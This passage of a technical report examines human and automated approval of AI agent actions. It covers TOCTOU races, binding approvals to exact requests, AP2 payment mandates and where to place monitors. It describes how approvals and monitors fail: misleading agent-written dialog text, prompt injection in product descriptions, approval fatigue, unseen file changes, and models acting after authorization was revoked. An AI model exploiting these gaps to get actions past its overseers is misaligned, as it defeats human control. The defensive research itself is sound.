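| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
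| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain: it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each display, and real approvers would see far fewer harmful requests. The volunteers also saw correct statements, whereas the monitor meant to produce them detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

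Approvers also need to see what the system will execute. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the dialog show the actual tool, object and recipient recorded by the monitor, not the agent's paraphrase. For the Acme payment, it should show the account number that the payment software has looked up, the account holder's name and the amount the bank will receive. Neither "Pay Acme" nor a claim that the server has not yet checked is enough. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people respond when an agent deceives them, similarly recommends warnings that interrupt the user and facts that are easy to verify.

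A system can execute exactly what a person approved and still fail, if the text the person read misdescribed the action (Wang, 2026, *Approval Laundering*). Claude Code's approval dialogs, for example, can include a description that the model writes. In 2 of Wang's 20 test runs, that description did not mention the file that the command touched. This figure comes from an automated word comparison, so it doesn't show whether a human reader would have been misled.

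### Who is responsible for a misleading dialog?

*GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, describes coding assistants whose approval dialogs named one file before the assistants wrote to a different one. The six vendors Wiz contacted disagreed about whether this was a product flaw.

Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as one and changed their software. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports by publication but had not released a fix. Anthropic initially closed the report about Claude Code as outside its threat model, meaning the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. It argued that the user had consented twice, first by confirming trust in the folder, which is required before a session starts there, and then by approving the specific prompt.

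Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that a person who sees the wrong file name cannot make a meaningful decision about the real file. According to Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, the industry has yet to settle whether a tool should protect its users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgment.

Anthropic also told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to add a warning to the dialog in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz published the statement, but its table still lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Neither company explains the discrepancy in its published account. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the real target and warn users before writing to sensitive files.

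A user who approves a change to one named file has not meant to allow a change to another, so the approval doesn't cover that other change, whoever is to blame. Having trusted the folder earlier doesn't widen the approval, because that is a broad decision the user makes once, often without reading most of the files, while the later prompt concerns a single edit. Anthropic's original argument still has some merit, since someone who trusts a project will usually let its tests run, and those tests can do a great deal of harm without any misleading dialog.

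The software is also much better placed than the user to prevent the mistake. It can look up the real target before it displays the dialog, while the user would have to inspect the file separately and know there was a reason to. Wiz recommends that tools make this check, warn clearly when the target lies outside the project and write nothing until the user approves. If Anthropic's dates are right, it had already decided to add such a warning before it told Wiz the problem was outside its threat model.

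## Why can an action that was safe when checked be unsafe when it runs?

An approval dialog can be accurate when a person reads it but out of date by the time the software acts. For example, a colleague might pay the Acme invoice in the meantime. Programmers knew this flaw, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), from file systems long before agents existed. Bishop and Dilger trace it to two research projects of the 1970s in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), and their explanation of how it arises applies to agents almost unchanged.

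### Two conditions for the flaw

The standard example is a program that runs with an administrator's rights but saves data for an ordinary user. Because the program can write to any file, it first checks whether the user may write to a file named, say, `/tmp/X`. If so, it opens `/tmp/X` and writes the data. But the operating system looks up the name once for the check and again when the program opens the file. If somebody makes `/tmp/X` refer to the password file between the two lookups, the program writes to the password file without having checked whether the user may do so.

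Bishop and Dilger break the flaw into two conditions that must both hold for anyone to exploit it. The *programming condition* is that the program has an interval between two operations, and the later one relies on something the earlier one established. The *environmental condition* is that someone untrusted can undo it during that interval. If `/tmp/X` were in a folder that only the administrator could alter, the program would still have the interval, but no untrusted user could exploit it.

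Reading the program's code can reveal only the programming condition, because the environmental condition depends on the machine. Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searches source code for pairs of operations on the same file name, and ran it on the mail program sendmail. It reported 24 possible intervals, and they checked these by hand and found that five were real. Whether anyone could exploit those five depended on who could write to certain folders on a given installation. They also note that no tool can recognise the flaw correctly in every program, which follows from a general theorem about computation.

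The Acme payment meets both conditions if the company checks the invoice some time before paying it and a colleague can pay it in between. Removing either condition prevents a second payment. The company could lock the invoice until the approver answers, which is inconvenient if the approver is away, or have the payment software check and pay in one indivisible step.

### Agents leave more time for change

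*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports that checking and opening a file took about 3 microseconds on a Linux machine. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single reasoning step of a web-browsing agent typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, more than a million times longer. Human review takes longer still. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed a median of 16 to 39 seconds per request with nothing else to do, and a request that arrives during a meeting may wait an hour.

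The environmental condition is also easier to meet, because agents often work on records that other people and programs are changing. *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a billing system in which one agent issues refunds and another freezes suspicious accounts. The refund agent checks a stolen account and finds nothing wrong. After 80 milliseconds, the other agent flags the account and begins to freeze it. At 150 milliseconds the refund agent pays out $4,800, and at 200 milliseconds the freeze takes effect. Anyone who looks at the account afterwards sees it correctly frozen, but the money has gone. Both agents did their jobs correctly, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

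Sometimes the approval itself changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares to deploy software and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The software stays the same, so a check that compares versions still passes. LangChain and OpenHands, two widely known toolkits for building agents, carry out an approved call without rereading the approval or the outside state it depended on.

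Authorization can change after an action is checked, and models don't reliably catch the change. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule, then changed the authorization partway through. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five mostly went ahead without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models and fewer for the other two.

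It is hard to say how often this happens in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something that its approval did not cover. Five were TOCTOU flaws, in which the product still relied on an approval after something had changed, such as a script being rewritten or a policy becoming stricter. In the other 12, nothing had changed and the approval had never covered the action. TOCTOU flaws may be more common than this sample suggests, because flaws that depend on timing are easier to miss.

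### Sixty-six office tasks

Few researchers have studied the flaw in agents, and only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey are mainly about it. The earlier of the two, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduces a set of test tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same.

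Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of the 66 tasks this way. They did not change anything between the calls or carry out an attack, so the count covers only what Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition. The high share is unsurprising, because most useful tasks begin with looking something up.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. In *prompt rewriting*, a model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check and then act. For example, a request to see whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest that the tasks were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan. A more basic obstacle is that if the agent has one tool for reading and another for writing, no wording can make them run as one step.

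The next defence, *state integrity monitoring*, tries to detect risky sequences of tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled every ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a use. While the agent works, the monitor stops any call that would complete such a pair. Unlike Bishop and Dilger's tool, which raised too many alarms, the monitor missed most of the vulnerable cases. It detected 25% of them when Lilienthal and Hong gave it the correct sequences, and 14% when they gave it the sequences that their agent actually planned. A tool's description doesn't show what a particular user wants or which facts the plan relies on.

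*Tool fusing* replaces a risky pair of calls with a single tool that performs both, with no model reasoning in between. In the workplace chat tasks, it cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The interval that matters may start when the agent first reads the data it relies on, before it writes the action. In one of the published logs, the agent reads a colleague's inbox and a web page, then writes a list of employees' hobbies to post on the company's site. The system then replaces the posting call with a fused tool that fetches a page and posts. Because the model has already written the text, a fresh copy of the page apparently comes too late to affect it. A fused tool protects the user only if it compares what it has just read with what the action assumes.

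With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, because 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable to begin with. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 56 tasks is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, the defences reduced the number of flagged runs from about eight to about five, and most of the vulnerable runs were never counted.

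### Web pages that change during planning

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens within a single step of a browser agent. The agent captures the page, a model chooses an action, and several seconds later the software clicks or types on the page, which may have changed in the meantime. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area the agent meant to click. A person would see the advertisement and wait, but the agent clicks on it.

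They tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, as when a pop-up covers a link or a rotating banner moves on.
- The data change. In one case, the agent may buy a plane ticket for up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after it has decided to buy.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case, including every case that involved changed data or an expiry. The 15 successes came from three agents that handled all five layout cases correctly, because they select a button or link as an object on the page instead of clicking at screen coordinates. If a pop-up covers the button, the click still goes to the button or does nothing. Selecting the object doesn't help when the button stays in place and the price next to it changes.

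The failures range in importance from buying a ticket that is too expensive, which costs money, to entering an expired password, which the website rejects. In two of the real-website cases, an agent failed if it reported a share or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old. The purpose-built pages are also timed to change while the agent is planning. The study therefore shows that these agents have almost no protection against such changes, but it doesn't measure how often the changes cause failures in ordinary browsing.

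To fix this, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's content and layout while the model was planning. Just before acting, the software checked this record, and if anything had changed, it canceled the action and alerted the user. They tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. With the check, it did not fail in any of ten runs per case, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. Adding a warning about page updates to the model's instructions made no measurable difference.

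Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agent still completed with the repair. They acknowledge that harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses, and a page that constantly refreshes its advertisements could stop the agent repeatedly. The repair also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning before. Only the browser could close this gap. They suggest that browsers could briefly freeze the relevant part of a page, or accept an action together with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and carry it out only if the condition still holds.

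### The chance of an accidental change

A simple calculation shows how much a shorter interval helps against accidents. Suppose that changes to a record happen at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that at least one falls within an interval of w seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λw).

If the record changes once every ten minutes on average, λ is 1/600. The rate is invented, but most of the intervals come from the two studies:

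| Interval between check and use | Length | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fused tools | 0.07 s | 0.012% |
| Browser agent with a last-moment check | 0.13 s | 0.022% |
| Separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 0.28% |
| Browser agent without the check | 10 s | 1.7% |
| Human review | 5 min | 39% |

For short intervals the chance is close to λw, so halving the interval roughly halves the risk. Over 10,000 actions, a change would occur between the check and the action about 28 times if they are separate tool calls, but only about once if they are fused into one call. With a five-minute human review, it would happen about 3,900 times. Human review can catch a bad action, but the facts are much more likely to change during the wait, so the system should check them again after the person approves.

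Not every change makes an action unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a validated data snapshot that an agent is about to release. Adding an audit note changes the record but leaves the release safe, whereas a failed validation makes it unsafe. If only one change in ten is harmful, λ should be ten times smaller, and the chance of a harmful change during a five-minute review falls from 39% to about 5%. A system could refuse to act after any change, but it would then block safe actions too. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a guard of this kind blocked every action.

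The formula can also underestimate the risk, because changes in an office are rarely independent. A colleague is most likely to pay the Acme invoice on the morning it arrives, when the agent is also trying to pay it.

### When someone chooses the moment

The calculation does not apply if an attacker controls the timing. An attacker who can tell when the check has finished can change the record immediately afterwards, however rarely it changes by accident. The interval only has to be long enough for the attacker to act, and an attacker who can slow the program down can lengthen it.

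Two papers about the file-system flaw show that such an attacker is easy to underestimate. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) wanted a defence that would work on many versions of Unix without modifying them. They first proved that if a program cannot check and open a file in one indivisible step, and the attacker can win every race against it, then no sequence of separate checks is secure. The attacker can present a permitted file at every check and a forbidden file at every other operation, so the program never detects an inconsistency.

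Dean and Hu therefore dropped the assumption that the attacker wins every race. In their defence, the program checks and opens the file once, then repeats both steps k more times and confirms each time that it has opened the same file. An attacker has to win at least 2k + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is p, and the races are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of about

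p^(2k + 1).

For k = 7 there are 15 races, so even an attacker who wins one race in ten succeeds only once in 10^15 attempts. That win rate seemed generous to the attacker. In Dean and Hu's experiments, an attack on a single race succeeded 14 times in a million on a single-processor computer and 117,573 times in a million on one with two processors. They recognised that an attacker might stay exactly in step with the program, and recommended random delays to prevent it.

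Borisov and colleagues replied a year later in a paper with the same main title. They attacked the defence with k = 7 on three operating systems and succeeded in 92, 98 and 100 out of 100 trials. They slowed down the program's file operations and detected when each one began, which made every race almost certain to succeed. A success rate of 92% over 15 independent races corresponds to about 99.4% for each race. Their attack still succeeded in 83 out of 100 trials when the repetition was increased to k = 1,000.

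Dean and Hu's multiplication was correct, but their value of p was too low. They had estimated it from how often their own attack program won, which depended on the attacker's skill as well as on the computer, and Borisov and colleagues were more skilled attackers.

The same doubt applies to the 0.13-second gap that remains in the browser defence. Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows only that planning takes 10 to 15 seconds and must guess when to change the page. The attack worked twice in 1,000 trials when the delay was fixed and three times when it was random. They argue that an attacker cannot see when planning ends and so cannot aim at the gap. Dean and Hu relied on a similar assumption. Jiang and colleagues did not simulate an attacker with better information. Even with a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding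 at least once.

Zheng and colleagues show that an extra check can fail to help if something changes after it. In a database test, they made each change happen between a separate check and the write that followed. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of 3,520 trials, the same rate as with no check. The test's design suggests that these were all the trials in which the change made the action unsafe. When the database tested the relevant condition as part of the write, no unsafe writes occurred under the same circumstances.

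Borisov and colleagues recommended a similar remedy for files. The privileged program starts a helper that has only the user's rights, and the helper tries to open the file. The operating system checks permission as part of opening it, and the helper passes back a handle, a direct reference to the opened file that does not depend on the file's name. This took 135 microseconds on their Linux machine, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's defence with k = 7, but it left an attacker no time to act between the check and the opening.

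## How can an approval be tied to exactly what runs?

*Binding* an approval ties it to exact values, objects and versions, and makes it void for anything else. A handle to an open file does much the same for a program, keeping it working on the file it checked even if the file's name later points elsewhere. If someone approves only "pay Acme", the payment software has to work out later what "Acme" means. It has very little left to work out if they approve one amount to one account for one invoice.

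### From a request to a single-use approval

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that binds approvals to what runs, and several other 2026 designs follow similar steps. The gateway runs on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, and handles all of the agent's consequential requests.

The first step is to resolve each name to the object it refers to. For a file, the gateway works out the full path and, where it can, follows any links. For the Acme payment, it would look up the account number. The gateway has to do this before anyone sees the request. Otherwise the approver cannot see which file or account the action will affect. The GhostApproval dialogs, for example, named one file while the software wrote to another.

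The gateway then puts the request into one standard form, because software can write the same request in several ways. In an example from *Faramesh* (2026), one email request lists the tool first, another lists the body first, and a third has an extra empty field. All three become the same text. Other differences matter, so a designer has to decide which ones to ignore. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) requires web addresses and identifiers to match byte for byte, but allows the lines of an itemised invoice to appear in any order. Repeated lines still count, so if the Acme invoice has two lines of €920, a copy with only one is a different request.

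Numbers need a standard form too. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest outside design they tested, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another programming language. The mismatch blocks a valid approval but doesn't let a wrong one through. Zhu and Wang recommend a published standard for writing JSON, the data format of most tool calls.

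Write *r* for the request in standard form. It should contain the tool, the arguments, the identity and version of each object, the requester and an expiry time. The gateway computes the digest

h = H(r),

where H is a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two requests with the same SHA-256 digest, so *h* can stand for *r*. The approver's phone signs *h* together with a fresh approval number, using a private key that the agent cannot reach. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that this phone approved this request. *SecureClaw* (2026) instead computes its digest with a secret key that only its trusted components share. The agent can't forge such a digest, but the digest proves nothing to an outsider, because any component with the key could have produced it.

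Finally, the executor takes the request *r′* that it is about to run and computes the digest again. It proceeds only if

H(r′) = h,

the signature is valid, the approval has not expired and nobody has used it before. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the approved request, and it refuses if the agent sends different arguments. The approval is then spent. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use up the approval before the tool starts and do not restore it if the tool fails. This is inconvenient, but a payment call that reports a failure may still have moved the money, so a second attempt under the same approval could pay twice.

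The signature doesn't prove that the approver saw the right request. The key used here, a phone's passkey, signs the digest without displaying what it stands for, so the approver depends on the page that the gateway shows. Kodathala and colleagues proved their binding properties with an automated prover and list this dependence among their assumptions. They also assume that the approver decides from the gateway's account of the request, not from the agent's explanation.

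When 15 language models acted as approvers, they refused 30% of harmful requests after reading the agent's description and 98% after reading the gateway's version. With the gateway's version, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

Many toolkits for building agents don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four allowed the action to change after approval. In LangGraph and Agno, for example, anyone with access to the paused task can replace its arguments and then resume it with a bare "approve". Developers who know about these gaps can close some of them in their own code.

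### The Acme payment

Suppose the monitor approves the payment at 10:00, with an expiry time of 10:30. The bound request names invoice 2071 at version 7, Acme's payee record at version 5, the account number in that record, and the amount of €1,840. At 10:10 someone changes the account number in Acme's record, and at 10:20 the executor starts work. The outcome depends on what the approval fixed:

| The approval fixed | What happens at 10:20 |
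|---|---|
| Only the name "Acme" | The money goes to the new account, which nobody approved |
| The account number | The money goes to the old account |
| The account number and the record's version | The executor refuses, and the gateway asks again |

Kodathala and colleagues' digest covers the resolved target but not the version of the record it came from, so their gateway would pay the old account. The approver allowed exactly that payment, and it is the right outcome if a fraudster changed the record. But if Acme really has moved to another bank, the payment may bounce or sit in an account the firm no longer checks.

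Binding the approval to the record's version catches both cases, because the executor reads the record again and finds version 6. The executor cannot tell whether the change is legitimate, so the new request should show both account numbers and who made the change. Binding does not help if the fraudster changed the record at 9:50, because the approval would then be tied to the wrong account.

Including the invoice's version in the approval also prevents a double payment. If a colleague pays the invoice by hand at 10:10, its version changes and the executor refuses the agent's payment. Making each approval single-use would not prevent the second payment, because the colleague's payment doesn't use up the agent's approval.

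### Three ways to remove the interval

The executor might read version 5 of Acme's record, find that everything matches and contact the bank a second later. It would miss any change made to the record during that second. The shorter interval makes an accident less likely, but an attacker could still exploit it.

One remedy is to hold an open handle to the object instead of looking up its name again. If the executor opens a script, then checks and runs it through the same handle, nobody can redirect it to another file in between. But another program may still be able to change the script's contents while it is open. The executor can avoid this by reading the script once into a private copy, computing the copy's digest and running the copy. Many online services offer no equivalent of a handle, and the nearest substitute is a permanent identifier, such as an account number.

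Another option is to make the update *conditional on an unchanged version*. The payment software can have its database mark invoice 2071 as "being paid" only if the invoice is still at version 7. The database checks the version and writes the new status in one operation, then reports whether it changed anything. If nothing changed, the software stops. This works only if every change to an invoice also raises its version number. If the payee records are in the same database, the software can lock and check Acme's record in the same transaction.

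The bank is outside that database, so the software must send the payment instruction separately. The instruction carries the approved account number, so later edits to Acme's record don't affect the payment. If the bank's reply is lost, the software has no record of whether the bank paid. It should send the instruction again with the same identifier so that the bank can recognise the repeat.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, found that in one draft protocol without such an identifier, a service could record an agent's spending, lose the reply and then record the same spending again when the agent retried. They found this in a mathematical model of the draft, not in a running service. Their repair records the request's identifier, cost and result together, so that a retry returns the earlier result.

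The most general remedy is to *combine the check and the use in one atomic operation*, which happens completely or not at all and leaves no gap between the two. The conditional update is an example. Single-use approvals also need an atomic operation, because if a program checks that an approval is unused and then records its use in a separate step, two copies of a request that arrive together can both pass the check.

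*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an instruction that stores an approval's one-time number only if it is not already stored, so a second copy of the approval fails. The program can delete numbers after a time limit because it rejects any approval older than that limit. In simulations, it stopped every replayed or redirected payment and added about 3.8 milliseconds per request. The comparison program, which had no check for either attack, stopped none.

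The record of used approvals also has to survive when developers restore an earlier state. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a used approval worked again after they restored the agent's saved state from before the action. The toolkits had recorded that the approval was used only in the state that the restoration replaced.

### A precedent in payments law

European banks already have to tie a customer's approval of a payment to its details. This requirement, called *dynamic linking*, is in Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical standards for authenticating payers. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the payer in a remote payment must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be linked to both, and changing either invalidates the code. They treat the requirement as current in their October 2026 paper, although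 the EU has been revising the payments directive it is based on.

An ordinary one-time code shows only that somebody has the right phone, so a criminal who tricks a customer into revealing it can use it to approve any transaction. A dynamically linked code for €1,840 to Acme won't approve a payment of €18,400 or a payment to another payee.

An approver can learn most of what a bank transfer will do from the amount and payee, but those details reveal little about an email or a software deployment. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks details while reviewing requests from office, travel and banking tasks. When the approver saw only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the approver could see every argument. The researchers assumed the approver's error rates, so the direction of the result is more informative than the figures.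 The gateway bound the approval to every argument in both versions, but binding it to a hidden argument mostly guarantees that the executor will carry out something the approver never saw.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies binding to purchases by agents. Suppose an agent is buying a desk lamp. The merchant writes down the items and the price and signs this *checkout*. The agent puts a digest of the signed checkout into two documents, called *mandates*. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both must contain the same value,

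H(signed checkout),

so neither mandate works for another basket or price.

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to authorize the purchase. If the user is present, a *trusted surface*, which is a screen whose software is not allowed to rely on a language model, displays the final checkout and payment and obtains the user's consent. If the user will be away, the trusted surface obtains consent beforehand to *open mandates*, which contain limits such as "a desk lamp for up to €80" and specify the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits. In this second mode, the user approves a class of purchases, and the agent ties that approval to a specific lamp.

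Version 0.2 added the second mode in April 2026. That month, Google announced it was donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, as Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, offers AP2 as an optional extension. The extension is active only if both the business and the shopping platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment to test for their August paper, *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own.

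Their main criticism is that signatures protect a purchase only after signing. Product descriptions, search results and messages from other agents influence what goes into the mandates, and AP2 does not secure them. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how an AP2 shopping agent ranked the products, so a user could receive a valid mandate for a product that the attacker had promoted. A user who is present can still reject the product on the trusted surface, but in the autonomous mode only the limits in the open mandate can prevent the purchase.

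Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system. The ratings are for deployments with no additional defences.

In another criticism, Lan and colleagues pointed out in February 2026 that AP2 did not require anyone to ensure that a mandate worked only once. Version 0.2 added defences against replay. It also forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But that rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. Kodathala and colleagues also found that AP2's sample code enforces a total budget only if the company using it keeps a running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the limit both pass, even if together they exceed it.

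Jiang, Yu and colleagues reported ten new problems in AP2, some of them in its binding. One function in the software kit compares a payment with the final checkout, and correctly rejects a mismatch, only if the programmer who calls it supplies the expected value. Otherwise, it can verify the payment without that comparison. Another function identifies merchants by name and website when an identifier is missing, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. Kodathala and colleagues had found that a misleading merchant name could not redirect a payment, but the merchants in that case had identifiers. These findings come from sample code and formal models, and a live payment system might have further checks.

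### What the digest leaves out

Binding works well for the Acme payment because a few values determine nearly everything that matters. It is much harder for the test suite. A digest of the command `pytest` stays the same even if somebody rewrites every test in the project. The approval therefore remains valid, and the shell runs exactly the approved command, even though that command now executes different code.

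In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 5,251 changes to 20 public software projects in which a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment script, relies on other files. Of these changes, 542 altered something that the approved operation reads, and in 296 of those (55%) the approved file itself stayed the same. One project contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%. Hossen chose projects that have such dependencies, so the figure doesn't describe software in general.

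The changes were all ordinary development, but an attacker could use the same route. In a demonstration on a copy of one project, Hossen lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero by editing one line in a settings file. A check of the approved policy file did not detect the change.

One fix is to compute the digest over every file the operation reads, which requires a list of those files. Hossen found that coding agents don't produce this list reliably. Codex and Claude Code, running models that were current in mid-2026 or somewhat older, included all the necessary files in 59 of 62 attempts. But in 16 attempts at the same deployment they produced five different lists, and two attempts left out every file that defined what to deploy. The digests were correct, so nothing in the approval record revealed the omission. Hossen recommends having the checking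 software compute the digest and building the list from a more reliable source than the agent, such as the inputs that the deployment tool reports.

Even a complete list covers only the project's files. Tests can also depend on installed packages, the date or a web page they download.

Strict binding also means asking for approval more often. In Hossen's sample, a standing approval tied to all the relevant files would have needed renewal after about one change in ten. The rate varied from 2% for policy files to 47% for reusable build steps. Approval to run a test suite would need renewal even more often, because a coding agent typically edits the code between runs, and a strict digest would require a new approval after each edit. People who face that many requests soon stop reading them, and an attacker can exploit this by sending requests until one is approved. Kodathala and colleagues limited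 how many requests an agent could send, but such attacks still succeeded against their simulated approver 45% to 60% of the time.

Products offer an "always allow" button, which approves a class of actions rather than one specific action. Hossen notes that Codex's standing approvals, like Claude Code's saved rules, match only the text of a command. The code editor Cursor had a similar problem with tool servers until a fix in 2025. After a user had approved a server's entry in the settings, Cursor accepted later changes to that entry without asking.

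A standing approval can be much narrower than this. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, a user who ticks "allow similar" signs a list of limits. For Acme, the list could fix the account and currency, cap the amount at €1,840 and allow three payments before an expiry time. The recipient can never vary. In their simulations, when the approver read requests but occasionally missed a changed recipient, the list cut the success rate of attempts to redirect a payment or message from 20% to zero. But when the approver accepted 30% of requests unread, the list raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click could authorize several later actions.

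## What does a monitor of tool calls fail to see?

A monitor that receives only the tool call can't tell what a project's tests will do when they run, because the command `pytest` is the same whether all the tests are harmless or one of them steals a file. Even a digest of every file in the project doesn't reveal what the tests will do.

Write o(x) for everything a monitor receives about an execution x. If two executions x and y satisfy

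o(x) = o(y),

the monitor has no basis for treating them differently. It can allow both or refuse both, and a more intelligent monitor would be in the same position. It could read the test files beforehand, but then it would have to predict what the code does, including any packages the code loads. Alternatively, developers can move the monitor closer to the effects, where the two runs start to differ.

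*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness that sends every tool call through the same permission gate, whether the tool is built in, a plug-in or on an MCP server. The gate settles all questions about a batch of calls before any of them starts. But it relies on each tool to declare its permission needs correctly, and Yu does not claim protection against a malicious tool that misreports its side effects.

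Rules that match the text of a command are weaker still. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, an automated system that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Four places to watch a test run

Suppose a stranger has contributed a test that reads a security configuration file and sends it to an outside server. Joos and Pradel included this attack in their experiments. A monitor in each of four places would receive different information about it:

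| Place of the monitor | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The command `pytest`, the folder and the user's request | Anything the tests do |
| Operating system call | Each file the tests open, each program they start, and a connection to a numeric address | The content of encrypted messages, or the reason for any of these actions |
| Network proxy | The server's name and, if the proxy decrypts the traffic, the stolen text | Changes to local files and programs |
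| Virtual machine boundary | Changed blocks on a virtual disk, and packets leaving the machine | The names of the files and programs behind them |

A *system call* is a program's request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program normally needs one to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a monitor of system calls can catch effects that a tool's author has hidden. But the monitor sees these effects in small pieces with little context. For example, installing a package and stealing data both appear as a connection to an address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

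A *network proxy* relays traffic between the machine and the outside world, and can recover more of what a network request means. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that works at this layer because any change to a website's data must reach the site as a request. A proxy could therefore also check a payment that the bookkeeping agent makes through the bank's website. It could not stop a test from deleting a local file, because the deletion sends nothing over the network.

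A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attack that takes over that kernel would defeat a monitor that depends on it, but not a monitor outside the virtual machine. However, the outside monitor receives numbered disk blocks instead of files, and reading a file that is already in memory causes no disk traffic. The virtual machine's boundary is therefore more useful for containing effects than for judging them. If the machine is disposable and holds no secrets, its owner can let the tests delete anything and check only what leaves the machine.

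Many agent sandboxes use containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the host computer's kernel. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a common program for running containers. The flaw let a specially built container reach the host's files through a leaked handle to a folder.

Monitoring at lower layers therefore exposes more effects but makes them harder to interpret. Researchers use the term *semantic gap* for the distance between what an agent intends and what its programs do on the machine. *AgentSight* (2025), a design for observing agents, tries to bridge this gap by combining a record of system calls with decrypted network traffic, which carries evidence of the agent's intentions.

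### How a monitor and the kernel come to disagree

Monitoring system calls has problems of its own, which security researchers documented long before anyone applied it to agents. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) catalogues mistakes found over several rewrites of Janus, a sandbox for ordinary applications. When an application in Janus asks to open a file, the kernel puts the application to sleep and passes the request to a monitor that runs outside the kernel. The monitor checks the request against a policy and allows or denies it. If the monitor allows it, the kernel carries out the original request.

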